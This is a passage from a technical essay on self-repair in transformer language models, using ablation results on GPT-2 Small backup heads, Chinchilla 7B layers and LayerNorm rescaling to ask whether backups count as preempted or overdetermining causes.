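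The margin fell by 11% here and by 5% in the earlier experiment, but the two studies used different prompts and different ablations. A participant in the discussion under *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, a post on how researchers test circuits, explains why the ablation matters for this task. Zero ablation removes both the signal that the next word should be a name and the signal for which name it is, while mean ablation over prompts full of names removes only the second. The first signal raises "Mary" and "John" equally, so it cancels in the margin, but later heads may still respond to its absence.

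### A graded response

In the neuron diagrams that philosophers use for preemption, the backup either fires or does not. To see whether the backup heads behave similarly, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers one at a time, starting with the one whose removal alone did the most damage. At each stage they measured the length of the backups' output vectors relative to the intact run, and how far the margin fell when they also removed one backup.

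| Name movers removed | Length of backup output | Loss from removing one backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.102 |

Both measures rise steadily, and neither shows a trend for randomly chosen heads. Removing a single backup from the intact model causes an average drop of 0.046, which is 45% of the drop it causes when all the name movers are gone. After the knockout, the backups' direct contribution to the margin roughly tripled, but their output vectors grew only 15% longer. The change was therefore mostly in the direction of their output, which came to favor "Mary" over "John".

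Gong and colleagues also weakened all three name movers together, scaling down their outputs in steps of a quarter. At half strength, the backups' output was 7.7% longer than in the intact run, almost exactly half of the 15% increase at full removal. The loss from removing a backup had also risen by about half as much as it does at full removal, so the backups respond gradually rather than switching on at a particular point.

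This differs from the formal example that motivates the paper's method, in which the backup contributes (1 − q)·a, where a is the backup's activation and q is 1 when the primary is present and 0 when it is absent. When the primary is present, the backup contributes zero, which is pure early preemption. For the measured heads, if their direct contribution rises as evenly as the other two quantities, the formula would be roughly 0.57 + 1.11·(1 − q), where q is now the fraction of the name movers' output that remains. The constant 0.57 is what the backup heads contribute even when the name movers are intact.

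### Freezing the backups

For step 3 of the three-way test, with the name movers removed, Gong and colleagues froze all eight backups at once. The margin fell by a further 0.57 ± 0.09, from 2.29 to about 1.72. The backups' intact contribution is also 0.57, but the match is a coincidence. Freezing eight random heads lowered the margin by 0.27 ± 0.37, so the backups account for some of the repair, although the random control is noisy.

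In the simplified model of the previous section, three quantities were identical: the rise in the backup's contribution, the loss from freezing it, and the extra damage from removing both groups beyond the sum of their separate effects. In GPT-2 Small they differ. The backups' direct contribution rose by 1.11, and the loss from freezing them was 0.57. The damage was 0.28 from removing the name movers alone, 0.30 from removing the backups alone, and 1.30 from removing all eleven heads, so the extra damage was 0.72.

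Two things could explain the gaps. When a researcher freezes the backups in layer 10, the heads in layer 11 and the later MLP layers receive a residual stream with less of "Mary" in it and can compensate in turn. Part of the rise of 1.11 may also come from normalization, because zeroing heads tends to shrink the final divisor, which enlarges every remaining contribution, including those of frozen heads. In a separate control, Gong and colleagues replayed the ablated runs with the intact run's divisors, and the backups kept about 81% of the growth in their effect on the output, so most of that growth is a real response by the heads.

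The eight documented backup heads are also not the ones that contribute most to repair. The same researchers froze eight heads, only three of them on the backup list, whose output sizes vary together with those of the name movers. This reduced the margin by 1.97, to about 0.3. Freezing eight heads chosen by the change in their direct contribution reduced the margin by 1.62, and that selection repeatedly included the negative name mover 10.7.

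### The exact margin and the winning name

Some of these interventions bear directly on the verdict. Most of the margins in the next table follow from the published losses by subtraction.

| Intervention | Average margin |
|---|---|
| None | 2.57 |
| Name movers zeroed | 2.29 |
| Backups zeroed, name movers in place | 2.27 |
| Name movers zeroed, backups frozen | about 1.7 |
| Name movers and backups zeroed | 1.27 |
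| Name movers' contributions deleted, everything else held | about 0.06 |

For the exact margin, the backups as a group are fairly clearly a case of partial overdetermination. Removing either the name movers or the backups lowers the margin by about 0.3, so both groups are causes of it by the simple test. The backups supplied 0.57 in the intact run and would have supplied 1.68 without the name movers, so about a third of their later output was already present and the rest was held back. The backups were already adding about half a logit in favor of the right answer, so they were not "dormant", nor were they a "counterweight", the description that Ahmad and colleagues prefer for compensating units.

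Which name wins is harder to judge. On average, "Mary" leads in the intact run, with the name movers zeroed, and, by about 1.7, with the backups frozen as well. In the three-way test, this pattern would indicate symmetric overdetermination if the rest of the model contributed the same amount in every run. But the components other than the name movers and backups contributed −0.51 in the intact run and +0.61 with the name movers zeroed. So "Mary" kept most of its lead with the backups frozen mainly because other heads no longer reduced its lead, and the backups' 0.57 was a small part of the reason.

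A fairer test of overdetermination is whether the backups' actual contribution would have been enough if the name movers had been removed and everything else had stayed as it was in the intact run. Subtracting the name movers' 2.52 from the margin of 2.57 leaves 0.06, which is smaller than the variation between seeds. On the average prompt, then, the backups' 0.57 was only about enough to offset the opposition from the rest of the model. An average so close to zero suggests that "Mary" would keep first place on many prompts and lose it on many others. On the prompts where it would lose, the name movers meet the second condition of Halpern's 2015 definition, because the effect fails without them when the other components are held at their actual values.

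Dyrkolbotn's doubt about frozen states applies here, because the negative heads keep suppressing "Mary" at full strength after the heads they were responding to are removed. Anyone who discounts the result for this reason has less evidence that the name movers were needed.

The case for calling the backups preempted causes is weaker for which name wins than for the margin. Gong and colleagues report that with the name movers and the documented backups all zeroed, eleven heads in total, the model still gets 71.4% of the prompts right. On those prompts, the 133 other heads are enough for "Mary" to beat "John". A backup can be a preempted cause of the win only where its response makes the difference once the primary head is gone, so for these eight heads that is possible on at most about three prompts in ten.

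### What the averages hide

Nearly all of these figures are averages over heads and prompts. Gong and colleagues published separate intact and knockout values for only one backup, head 10.6, which they present as a concrete example of a dormant backup. It contributed +0.07 to the margin in the intact run, about a third of the +0.21 it contributed after the knockout. Both values match the average of the eight backups (0.57/8 and 1.68/8), so the head is typical. With the name movers still in place, it gave "Mary" an attention weight of 0.29, so it was already attending to the right name.

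The other seven could be distributed in many ways. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 can't respond to the name movers, so nearly all of the rise must come from the six later heads. As a hypothetical example, if the two layer-9 heads supplied 0.30 of the 0.57, the other six would have gone from 0.27 to about 1.38, so only a fifth of their later output would have been present in the intact run. If 11.2 was pushing toward "John", some of the remaining five must have contributed more than the average suggests. Head 9.0 is presumably one of the backups that Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found largely unchanged by the removal, and head 10.6, which tripled, may be their exception.

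There is some evidence for backups that were closer to dormant. Gong and colleagues built a second list without using responses to a knockout. They took heads that attend to the right name and can copy it, set aside the three with the largest direct contribution (which turned out to be 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), and kept five that contributed little. Three of the five were among the eight backups already documented, and the other two, 11.1 and 11.6, were new. After the knockout, the direct contribution of these five rose by 0.19, against 0.05 for comparable heads from the same layers. Freezing the five caused a drop of 0.51, against 0.13 for the comparison heads. Early preemption predicts heads like these, which can move names but contribute little in the intact run.

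The variation between prompts is less well known. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports results for GPT-2 Small on every combination of names, places and objects that fits half of the original templates, about 9 million prompts. The wrong name outscored the right one on 1.35% of them, so on those prompts there was no correct prediction for the name movers to cause. The model did much worse with some names than with others. How active each backup was presumably also varied between prompts, but Gong and colleagues report only averages for the hand-off.

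### Why a model would have backups

Wang and colleagues guessed, but didn't test, that the backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

Rushing and Nanda offer another explanation, which they call speculative. Under their iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction, and many components reduce its remaining error. This differs from a common picture of transformers, in which early layers prepare intermediate results that later layers need. Applied to names, the idea is that some early component writes a signal that a name needs moving. The first capable head that reads the signal moves the name, and its output also signals that the task is complete. If a researcher ablates that head, the original signal remains in the stream and a later head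 moves the name.

This mechanism would produce early preemption, since the name mover's own output would keep the backup from starting.

In their most direct test, they fed the backups the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backups began moving names. This supports the idea that the same signal can drive both groups. It doesn't identify what normally holds the backups back, because the transplant is equivalent to deleting every head and MLP layer in between, any of which could be responsible. The test also can't apply to backup heads 9.0 and 9.7, because they already read the same stream as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, so the transplant from layer 9 changes nothing for them. Rushing and Nanda write that the name movers sit in earlier layers than the backups, which is true of the layer-9 name movers and the six later backups but not of every head in the two groups.

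Rushing and Nanda also looked for heads that respond to their own output. They ran a model, added one head's output to that head's own input, and ran the model again. Some heads then contributed less, and they call these heads self-repressing. Their main example is head 21.1 of GPT-2 Medium, whose contribution fell further when they scaled the added output to three and then five times its normal size. This would be expected if the output carries a signal that the task is complete. But other heads contributed more after the same treatment, some showed a mixture of both effects, and head 21.1 is not one of the name movers in GPT-2 Small.

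On a broader range of prompts from ordinary text, Rushing and Nanda found that the supposed backup heads move names themselves. "Backup" would then describe only what these heads do on one type of sentence, and a head's role could differ from prompt to prompt.

They also report, as anecdotal evidence against the hypothesis, that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired. They suggest that these tasks may be so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them. Some circuits also depend on a fixed order of steps. For example, the name movers need the S-inhibition heads to direct their attention, and later layers can't easily repeat such a sequence. The hypothesis may therefore hold for name moving but fail for much else.

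The measurements of Gong and colleagues fit the error-reducing version better than the version with a signal that the task is complete. If that signal worked like a switch, the backups should contribute nothing until the name movers are gone. Heads that reduce the remaining error should instead respond in proportion to its size and keep contributing while the prediction is short of its target, which matches the graded rise and the 0.57 in the intact run. But such heads would also push "Mary" down when earlier heads have overshot, and do so less when those heads are removed, as many of the other 133 heads seem to do. The hypothesis is therefore consistent with both a preempted backup and a released suppressor, and it doesn't determine which of the two a particular head was on a particular prompt.

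## Ablated attention layers in Chinchilla 7B

The measurements on GPT-2 Small used a handful of sentence templates. McGrath and colleagues studied the Hydra effect in a much larger model, Chinchilla 7B, completing factual statements. They removed whole attention layers and saw two kinds of compensation. A later attention layer raised the answer's score by more than before, and late MLP layers, which had been lowering the score, lowered it by less.

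### The experiment

Chinchilla 7B has about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. In each layer, the attention heads write to the residual stream before the MLP does. The prompts came from Counterfact, an existing dataset of factual statements built to test methods of editing a model's knowledge. Each entry has a subject such as "Honus Wagner", a relation such as "professionally plays the sport of", the true answer (baseball) and a false alternative. McGrath and colleagues made each prompt from the subject and relation, without either answer, and ran all 1,209 prompts. They scored each run by the logit of the token the intact model ranked first, minus the average logit across the vocabulary.

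For most prompts and layers, a layer's direct effect was larger than the drop in logit from ablating it. To find out what made up the difference, McGrath et al. measured the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer in the intact run. They then replaced one layer's output at the last position, let the later layers recompute, and measured the direct effects again. The replacements were the layer's outputs on 15 other Counterfact prompts, and their average direct effect was about zero.

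They didn't carry out step 3 of the three-way test, which would have meant removing one layer while freezing a later one.

McGrath and colleagues first give examples in which they ablate layers with a large direct effect. When they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the top token, while the contributions of the other attention layers barely changed. Many of the MLP layers had smaller effects. In the intact run, these layers strongly lowered the token's logit when an attention layer had strongly raised it, and they lowered it less once that attention layer was removed. McGrath and colleagues call this "erasure". They describe the evidence from the examples as "largely anecdotal", so they then ablated every layer on every prompt.

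### How much the later layers make up

To put a number on the response, they add up the changes in all the later layers. Suppose the researcher ablates attention layer k. Let Aⱼ and Mⱼ be the direct effects of attention layer j and MLP layer j in the intact run, and let A′ⱼ and M′ⱼ be the same quantities in the ablated run. The compensatory effect is

CE = Σ (A′ⱼ − Aⱼ) for j = k+1 to 32, plus Σ (M′ⱼ − Mⱼ) for j = k to 32

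The second sum starts at k because the MLP in the ablated layer reads the stream after the attention heads have written to it. Each term is the b′ − b of the three-way test for one later layer, so the total, like the self-repair formula, is limited because it doesn't include the intact contributions.

For each attention layer, McGrath and colleagues then fitted a straight line across the prompts, relating the layer's direct effect to the compensation that followed its ablation. The two correlate strongly only at intermediate depths. Ablating an early layer does a lot of damage, but early layers have almost no direct effect to restore, and the last layers have few components after them that could compensate. The fit is best at layer 23, where it explains 92% of the variance. At every layer past 13 the slope is below one, so each extra logit of direct effect came with less than one extra logit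 of compensation. Compensation was strongest when a middle layer was ablated, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logit.

So if a middle layer contributed one logit to "baseball", removing it would typically lower the token's logit by about 0.3. By the simple test, the layer is a cause of the logit's exact value. The experiment doesn't settle whether the layer is also a cause of "baseball" ranking first, because McGrath and colleagues tracked the token's logit but not its rank.

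The source of the compensation changes with depth. After ablations of earlier layers, most of the response comes from attention. By layer 22 the MLP response is the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response comes from the erasing MLPs, which suppress less after the ablation. Layer 23 also has the tightest fit in the study, 92%, which McGrath and colleagues describe as variance explained by the Hydra effect. But if that name means one attention layer taking over from another, layer 23 is a poor example of it.

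### Two toy equations

McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show how an ablation can leave an output unchanged. An input u sets a component x, so that x = u in the intact run, and the output is

y = x + f(x, u)

where f stands for everything downstream. They ask which functions f keep y the same when a researcher sets x to 0, and give two:

- erasure: f = −x
- self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

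The self-repair function is early preemption by construction, since f contributes nothing when x has its normal value and supplies all of u when x is missing. The erasure function is a suppressor. It cancels x in the intact run and has nothing to cancel when x is missing, so y is zero in both cases.

The self-repair function is also a switch, since any departure from x = u, however small, turns the backup fully on. A gradual backup would be f = u − x, which supplies exactly what is missing. With u = 2, the three functions give:

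| Function | f in the intact run | f with x halved | f with x removed | Change in f on removal | y in the intact run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair (switch) | 0 | 2 | 2 | +2 | 2 |
| Gradual backup | 0 | 1 | 2 | +2 | 2 |
| Erasure | −2 | −1 | 0 | +2 | 0 |

The "change" column shows the compensatory effect, which is the same in every row. The gradual backup and the eraser differ only by the constant u, so they respond identically to any change in x. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at the level of f in the intact run, which is 0 for the backup and −2 for the eraser.

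### Which equation fits which layers

McGrath and colleagues report that late MLP layers often lower the top token's logit in the intact run, and that this reduction weakens when a researcher removes an attention layer that promotes the token. The erasure equation describes this well, except that the real erasure is only partial, because the token still ranks first in the intact run. This part of the compensation is neither early preemption nor overdetermination, because the MLPs had no separate process for producing "baseball" that the attention layer could have stopped or duplicated.

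The self-repair equation implies that attention layer 20 contributed nothing while layer 18 was intact. McGrath and colleagues plot layer 20's contribution without giving a value, and in the text they say only that its impact grows. Their condition for the Hydra effect requires only that a later layer's direct effect be larger in the ablated run than in the intact one, whatever its starting level.

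The growth in layer 20's contribution rules out symmetric overdetermination, in which the layer would already have made its full contribution. The remaining possibilities are early preemption if its contribution started near zero, partial overdetermination if it started clearly above zero, and partly released suppression if it started below zero. Partial overdetermination is plausible because the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, as a group, were already supplying about a third of their later output, though that is a different model doing a different task. Layer 20 is a backup in the sense that its support grows, but the reported results don't establish that it was dormant.

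### A line across prompts is not a dial within one

McGrath and colleagues describe the effects as approximately linear. Each point in their regressions is a different prompt with the layer fully ablated, so the linear fit describes how the effects vary across prompts. It doesn't show whether later layers would contribute slightly more if layer 18 contributed slightly less on the same prompt.

In the toy switch, removing x brings 1 unit of compensation on a prompt with u = 1, 2 units on a prompt with u = 2, and so on. Plotted across prompts, the points lie exactly on a line with a slope of one, even though the backup is either off or fully on for each prompt. The same thing could happen in Chinchilla, because a prompt that gives layer 18 strong evidence for "baseball" may give layer 20 the same strong evidence, whether or not layer 20 uses it while layer 18 is working.

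Finding a graded response requires holding the prompt fixed and weakening the layer step by step, as Gong and colleagues did with the name movers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on whole layers, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They multiplied what one layer adds to the stream by factors from 0 to 2 and measured the cosine similarity between the next layer's output and the first layer's original output. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

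In the intact run, the similarity between neighboring layers' outputs averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly undid the one before. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled the output of the first layer in a pair, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and the similarity changed almost linearly with the scaling factor. When they removed the first layer's output, the similarity turned positive, most strongly in the earlier layers, and the next layer wrote some of what was missing. Under the three-way test, the next layer changed from a suppressor to a supporter.

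They also measured how the next layer responds to very small changes in its input. Along the fifty directions in which the first layer's output was strongest, which together account for at least 15% of its variance, the responses clustered around −1, where the next layer completely cancels an increase, and +0.5, where it adds half as much again. Both the erasure function and the gradual backup give a response of −1, so the evidence for suppression is the negative similarity in the intact run.

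These results make a graded response in Chinchilla more likely but don't establish it. Patrawala and colleagues measured directions in the residual stream, and a layer can reverse part of its neighbor's output without changing the score of the top token. The correction they found also comes almost entirely from the next layer, whereas layer 20 is two layers after layer 18. It occurs mostly in the first two thirds of the network, and Chinchilla's erasing MLPs come late. They also warn that complete removal puts a model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and that the boost they saw under complete removal may have a different cause from the correction.

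### Several heads in one number

An attention layer's direct effect is the sum of its heads' effects, which can have opposite signs. If layer 20 contributed about zero in the intact run, its heads might all have contributed about zero, or one might have added 0.5 to "baseball" while another subtracted 0.5. A rise of 0.3 in the total could then come from larger positive effects, smaller negative effects, or both.

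Layer 10 of GPT-2 Small contains name mover 10.0, the four backup heads 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10, and the negative name mover 10.7. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that the backup and negative heads compensate by different mechanisms. When the name movers are ablated, the backup heads attend more to the correct name and so raise its score more, while the negative heads attend less to it and so lower its score less. The paper attributes 39% of the self-repair on the name task to two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10. A study that measured only whole layers would have added 10.7's weaker suppression to the backups' larger contributions and reported that one attention layer grew to compensate, much as McGrath and colleagues report for layer 20 of Chinchilla 7B.

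The ablated layer raises the same problem. Its direct effect is the net effect of its heads, and resampling the whole layer removes the heads that promoted the token along with any that opposed it. It also removes information those heads passed to later layers. McGrath and colleagues point out that layer 20 may be replacing this information as well as the lost contribution to the logit, and that only experiments with several ablations at once could separate the two.

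They acknowledge that whole layers are probably too coarse a unit, and they leave open whether the same heads serve as replacements from one prompt to the next. Answering that question would require measuring single heads both with and without the primary component. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of the intact model aren't enough by constructing a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component that look identical until the primary is removed. Measurements taken only after ablation can't distinguish a dormant backup from a head that was active all along, because both look important then.

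### Does dropout explain the backups?

Chinchilla 7B repairs itself even though it was trained without dropout or the related methods that skip whole layers at random. This is evidence against Wang and colleagues' guess that backup heads come from dropout, and McGrath and colleagues conclude that they have disproved it.

The Hydra Effect shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout, so dropout can't be a general explanation. Dropout may still have produced the replacement heads in GPT-2 Small or strengthened them. The comparison is also uneven, because the dropout hypothesis is about replacement heads and much of Chinchilla's compensation comes from weaker erasure by MLPs. Layer 20 is a better counterexample than the MLPs, provided that its growth comes from heads that promote the answer.

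Individual heads may show the same result. According to a commenter on *a walkthrough of interpretability in the wild w authors*, one of Wang's co-authors mentions that GPT-Neo, another model trained without dropout, seems to have some backup heads. This surprised the commenters, who had expected dropout to be the cause of backup heads. This second-hand remark includes no measurements, so it is weak evidence.

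Dropout may even discourage correction between neighboring layers. Patrawala and colleagues found this correction in five of seven model families, and they suggest that the two exceptions, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, may lack it because both designs use dropout. Two families are weak evidence, especially since they differ from the rest in many other ways. But if the suggestion is right, models trained with and without dropout could both repair themselves while relying on different mixtures of backup and suppression.

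If dropout isn't the cause, self-repair needs another explanation. McGrath and colleagues find it puzzling because it protects the model against damage that never occurs in use, and so looks like a waste of parameters. They suggest that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, may occasionally break a component during training, in which case the network would benefit from having others that can compensate for it. They call this "natural dropout" but stress that it is a conjecture, and they mention superposition (the packing of many features into overlapping directions) as an alternative that others have proposed.

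The puzzle applies to only part of the compensation, though. An MLP that lowers an overshooting token does so in every ordinary run and eases off after an ablation as a by-product, so this change need not be explained as protection against damage. The same goes for the correction between neighboring layers, which Patrawala and colleagues observed in unaltered runs. In OLMo 7B, which has published training checkpoints, this correction was absent 5% of the way through training, had begun to appear by 21%, and strengthened after that. A layer that was already contributing would not be idle capacity either. Natural dropout is needed to explain only the support that is absent from the intact run, and for layer 20 nobody has reported how much of the support that was.

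## Single heads ablated on ordinary text, and the part played by LayerNorm

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers on prompts that each had one factual answer. Rushing and Nanda instead removed one attention head at a time while models processed text from The Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, code and other text on which the Pythia models were trained. They also found repair, but it varied widely from token to token, and part of it came from the final normalization rather than from any head or MLP layer.

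### A million tokens of The Pile

Rushing and Nanda tested Pythia models of several sizes, GPT-2 Small and Medium, and Llama 7B. They used a million tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 models and fewer for Llama 7B. At each position, they recorded a head's direct effect on the logit of the token that came next in the text. They then resample-ablated the head and measured how much that logit changed. In Pythia-1B, ablating many of the heads lowered the logit by less, on average, than the head's direct effect.

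A head usually has a sizable direct effect on only a small share of tokens. Rushing and Nanda therefore kept, for each head, the 2% of tokens (20,000 of a million) on which its direct effect was largest. On these tokens, many heads in the later layers showed repair. The repair was incomplete on average, because removing a head still lowered the logit by a small but noticeable amount.

Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 seemed to be repaired on average, but the amount of repair varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the rest of the model made up for far less than the lost direct effect, and sometimes it made up for more, so that the model predicted the right token more strongly without the head. For heads 23.1 and 20.14, the direct effect did not predict the loss at all. Head 20.14 did have substantial direct effects,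 so Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may repair some heads almost completely. McGrath and colleagues had seen similarly weak correlations for some whole layers. Rushing and Nanda had expected cleaner results from single heads, because removing one head disturbs the model less, but did not find them.

Because of this noise, a head's causal role can't be settled once for all prompts, and it can differ between tokens only a few lines apart. When the logit falls by the head's full direct effect, there was no net compensation, and the head is a cause of the logit's exact value by the simple test. The head fails that test on a token where the logit doesn't move, and early preemption is then a possible explanation. These plots can't be used to distinguish preemption from the alternatives because they don't show what the later components contributed in the intact run.

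The measurements also give little information about which token the model ranks first, because Rushing and Nanda scored the token that actually came next, whatever its rank.

### How a smaller divisor restores a logit

Some of the repaired heads in Pythia-1B were in its last layer. In Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer read the same input in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after a head in the last layer. Only the final normalization can respond when such a head is removed.

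The repair works as follows:

1. The researcher replaces the head's output, which changes the residual stream at the last position.
2. The new stream is usually shorter, so the number that LayerNorm divides by falls from S to S′.
3. The model divides every remaining contribution by S′ instead of S, which multiplies each one by S/S′.
4. The token's logit therefore recovers part of what it lost, although no other component has changed its output.

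To get the exact change, let ΔDE be the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the old divisor S. With that divisor, the new logit would be logit + ΔDE. With the new one it is (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE). Subtracting the original logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the token's logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02, and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the smaller divisor offsets 0.29 of the loss.

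Subtracting ΔDE from both sides gives the repair directly:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) · (logit + ΔDE)

The second bracket, 14.5 in the example, is what the rest of the model had already contributed. The size of the repair depends mainly on this number and the ratio of the divisors, and only slightly on how much the removed head contributed, so the repaired share can take almost any value. In every row below, the lost direct effect is 0.5.

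| Intact logit | S/S′ | Change in logit | Repair | Share of the lost 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.02 | −0.41 | 0.09 | 18% |
| 15 | 1.02 | −0.21 | 0.29 | 58% |
| 15 | 1.05 | +0.23 | 0.73 | 145% |
| 15 | 0.99 | −0.65 | −0.15 | −29% |

The third row shows overcorrection without any backup. Some of the noise on ordinary text could arise this way, since both the logit and the ratio change from token to token.

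### Why the divisor usually falls

S is proportional to the length of the residual stream, once LayerNorm has subtracted the mean of its entries. Whether removing a head shortens the stream depends on the direction of the head's output. Write r for the rest of the stream and c for the head's output. Then

|r + c|² = |r|² + 2 r·c + |c|²

The middle term is positive when the head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest. Rushing and Nanda expect this to be common when a head strongly supports the correct token, because other components probably support it too.

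To use invented numbers, let r have length 100 and c length 10, with a cosine similarity of 0.2. The intact stream then has length √10,500, or about 102.5. Zero ablation leaves only r, with length 100, so the ratio of intact to ablated length is about 1.025. If resampling replaces c with an output that also has length 10 but is orthogonal to r, the new length is √10,100, or about 100.5, and the ratio is about 1.02. Resampling therefore tends to change the divisor less than zero ablation does, because the replacement output restores some of the lost length.

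Rushing and Nanda's measurements follow this order. They chose head 11.2 of Pythia-160M because it shows the effect well, and compared the LayerNorm divisors with and without ablation on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The intact divisor was larger than the ablated one on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. With another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting it. However, zero ablation isn't always the most disruptive, since all three methods change the divisor by similar amounts for one last-layer head in GPT-2 Small.

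### Three estimates of its size

To estimate how much self-repair comes from normalization, Rushing and Nanda ablated many heads and, for each, added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, using the divisor from the intact run. They attributed the remaining self-repair to the final LayerNorm. Across many layers and models, this remainder averaged about 30% of the removed head's direct effect on the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest.

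Rushing and Nanda call the 30% average directional rather than precise. Some tokens gave extreme fractions, so they capped each one between 0% and 100% before averaging. They point out that the average could mean that normalization repairs more than the whole direct effect on 30% of tokens. Their discussion also describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 0.5, normalization restores 0.15 and later heads restore another 0.15, then normalization accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the repair.

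Two studies from 2026 report much smaller roles for normalization, but they measured different things.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What the percentage describes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | one head, resampled | share of the head's direct effect restored by the final LayerNorm | about 30% |
| Gong and colleagues | three name movers, zeroed | share of the backups' growth that remains with all LayerNorm divisors fixed | about 80% |
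| Ahmad and colleagues | one or two neurons, moved toward their value on an opposite statement | share of a later neuron's change that rescaling could explain | at most 4.5% |

Gong and colleagues fixed the divisor of every LayerNorm in GPT-2 Small at its intact value, including those that normalize the input to each layer. For each head, they measured how much more removing it shifted the model's output distribution once the name movers were gone. With the divisors fixed, the average of this growth fell only from 0.076 to 0.062 for the backups, and from about zero to −0.030 for the other heads. Rescaling had therefore inflated the apparent importance of the other heads after the ablation.

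Ahmad and colleagues audited three example neurons, each in a different model, on a task of judging statements true or false. If rescaling were the only change, a neuron's contribution E would become gE, where g is LayerNorm's original divisor divided by its new one, so rescaling could account for a change of at most |g − 1| × |E|. This was no more than 0.6% of the observed change when they set the upstream neurons to their values on the opposite statement, and no more than 4.5% when they pushed those neurons up to four times as far. In half of the tabulated cases, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction. All three neurons also went from opposing the model's answer to supporting it, which rescaling can't explain, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign.

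A small change in the divisor can change a logit substantially while barely changing one component's contribution. If S/S′ is again 1.02, a backup head that contributes 0.07 in the intact run would contribute 0.0714 after rescaling. If its measured contribution rises to 0.21, as head 10.6's did in GPT-2 Small, rescaling explains about 1% of the rise. The same ratio adds 0.29 to the logit of a token whose remaining contributions total 14.5. Rushing and Nanda's 30% is therefore compatible with rescaling explaining almost none of the response in particular backup heads.

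The 4.5% bound also doesn't apply to ordinary ablation. Moving a neuron toward an opposite value can lengthen the stream, and in one of the audited models the divisor grew enough to lower g to 0.89. Ahmad and colleagues note that deletion tends to shrink the stream, and they recommend freezing the divisor as a control in studies that delete components.

In a different setting, Gupta and colleagues removed ten name-retrieving heads from GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 logits of repair. Growth in the remaining components, excluding the suppressing heads, supplied 0.51 of this. That leaves 0.46 for weaker suppression and normalization together, which is a rough ceiling on normalization's contribution.

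### What the verdict is when only the divisor changes

In the clean case, where the ablated head is in Pythia's last layer, every contribution that LayerNorm's smaller divisor amplifies was already present in the intact run at nearly the same size. No dormant process starts up, so this is not early preemption.

Whether the case is overdetermination depends on which token has the highest logit, and the change in LayerNorm's divisor doesn't affect that. Apart from a fixed offset that LayerNorm adds to each token's logit, a new divisor multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, which stretches the gaps between them but can't change their order.

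Suppose again that the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 to it and nothing to the closest competing token's logit, and S/S′ is 1.02.

| Rival's intact logit | Lead in the intact run | Head removed, divisor fixed | Head removed, divisor free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.8 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.31 |
| 12 | +3 | +2.5 | +2.55 |

The correct token's logit shows 58% repair in both rows. In the upper row, the token still loses first place, so by the simple test the head was a cause of the win, despite the repair. The smaller divisor puts the token slightly further behind. In the lower row, the other components would have put the token first without the head, even with the old divisor.

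Even the lower row may not be overdetermination, which requires that the removed head was also enough on its own to make the token win. If a head adds 0.5 to a lead of 3, the token would probably lose with that head as its only support. An analyst can check whether the head and the other components supporting the token were each enough by measuring their contributions in the intact run, with the LayerNorm divisor held fixed.

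For the exact logit, the repair is only a change of scale. The head is still a cause of the logit's value by the simple test unless the amplification exactly cancels the loss of the head's contribution. If it does, the head fails the simple test but still counts as a cause under Halpern's 2015 definition, because ablating it with the divisor frozen at its intact value lowers the logit by the full direct effect. As in Halpern's example of the train and the rejoining tracks, the cause fails the simple test because of a variable that has no process of its own.

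### Is self-repair a by-product of ablation?

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose, but they found that the part due to LayerNorm is a side effect of how ablation changes the length of the residual stream. They warn that many other observed cases may also be uninteresting consequences of putting the model in an abnormal state. Ablation can create a combination of activations that no input would produce, and training never prepared the model to respond sensibly to it.

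*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared natural activations with those produced by three popular intervention techniques, measuring how far one distribution must be moved to match the other. All three techniques produced activations further from the natural ones than ordinary variation would explain, even where the model still behaved accurately. Good behavior is therefore not enough to rule out an abnormal internal state. None of the three techniques was plain ablation of a head, so the result doesn't show how abnormal the internal state becomes after ablation.

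The objection applies only to claims that depend on ablation. A later component's contribution in the intact run can be measured without it, so a finding that a backup was already active, or was suppressing the answer, still stands. Early preemption also requires a claim about what the backup would have done without the primary, and the evidence for that claim comes from the ablated run. If a backup responds only in states that no prompt could produce, calling it a preempted cause describes something the model can do under intervention but may never do in ordinary use.

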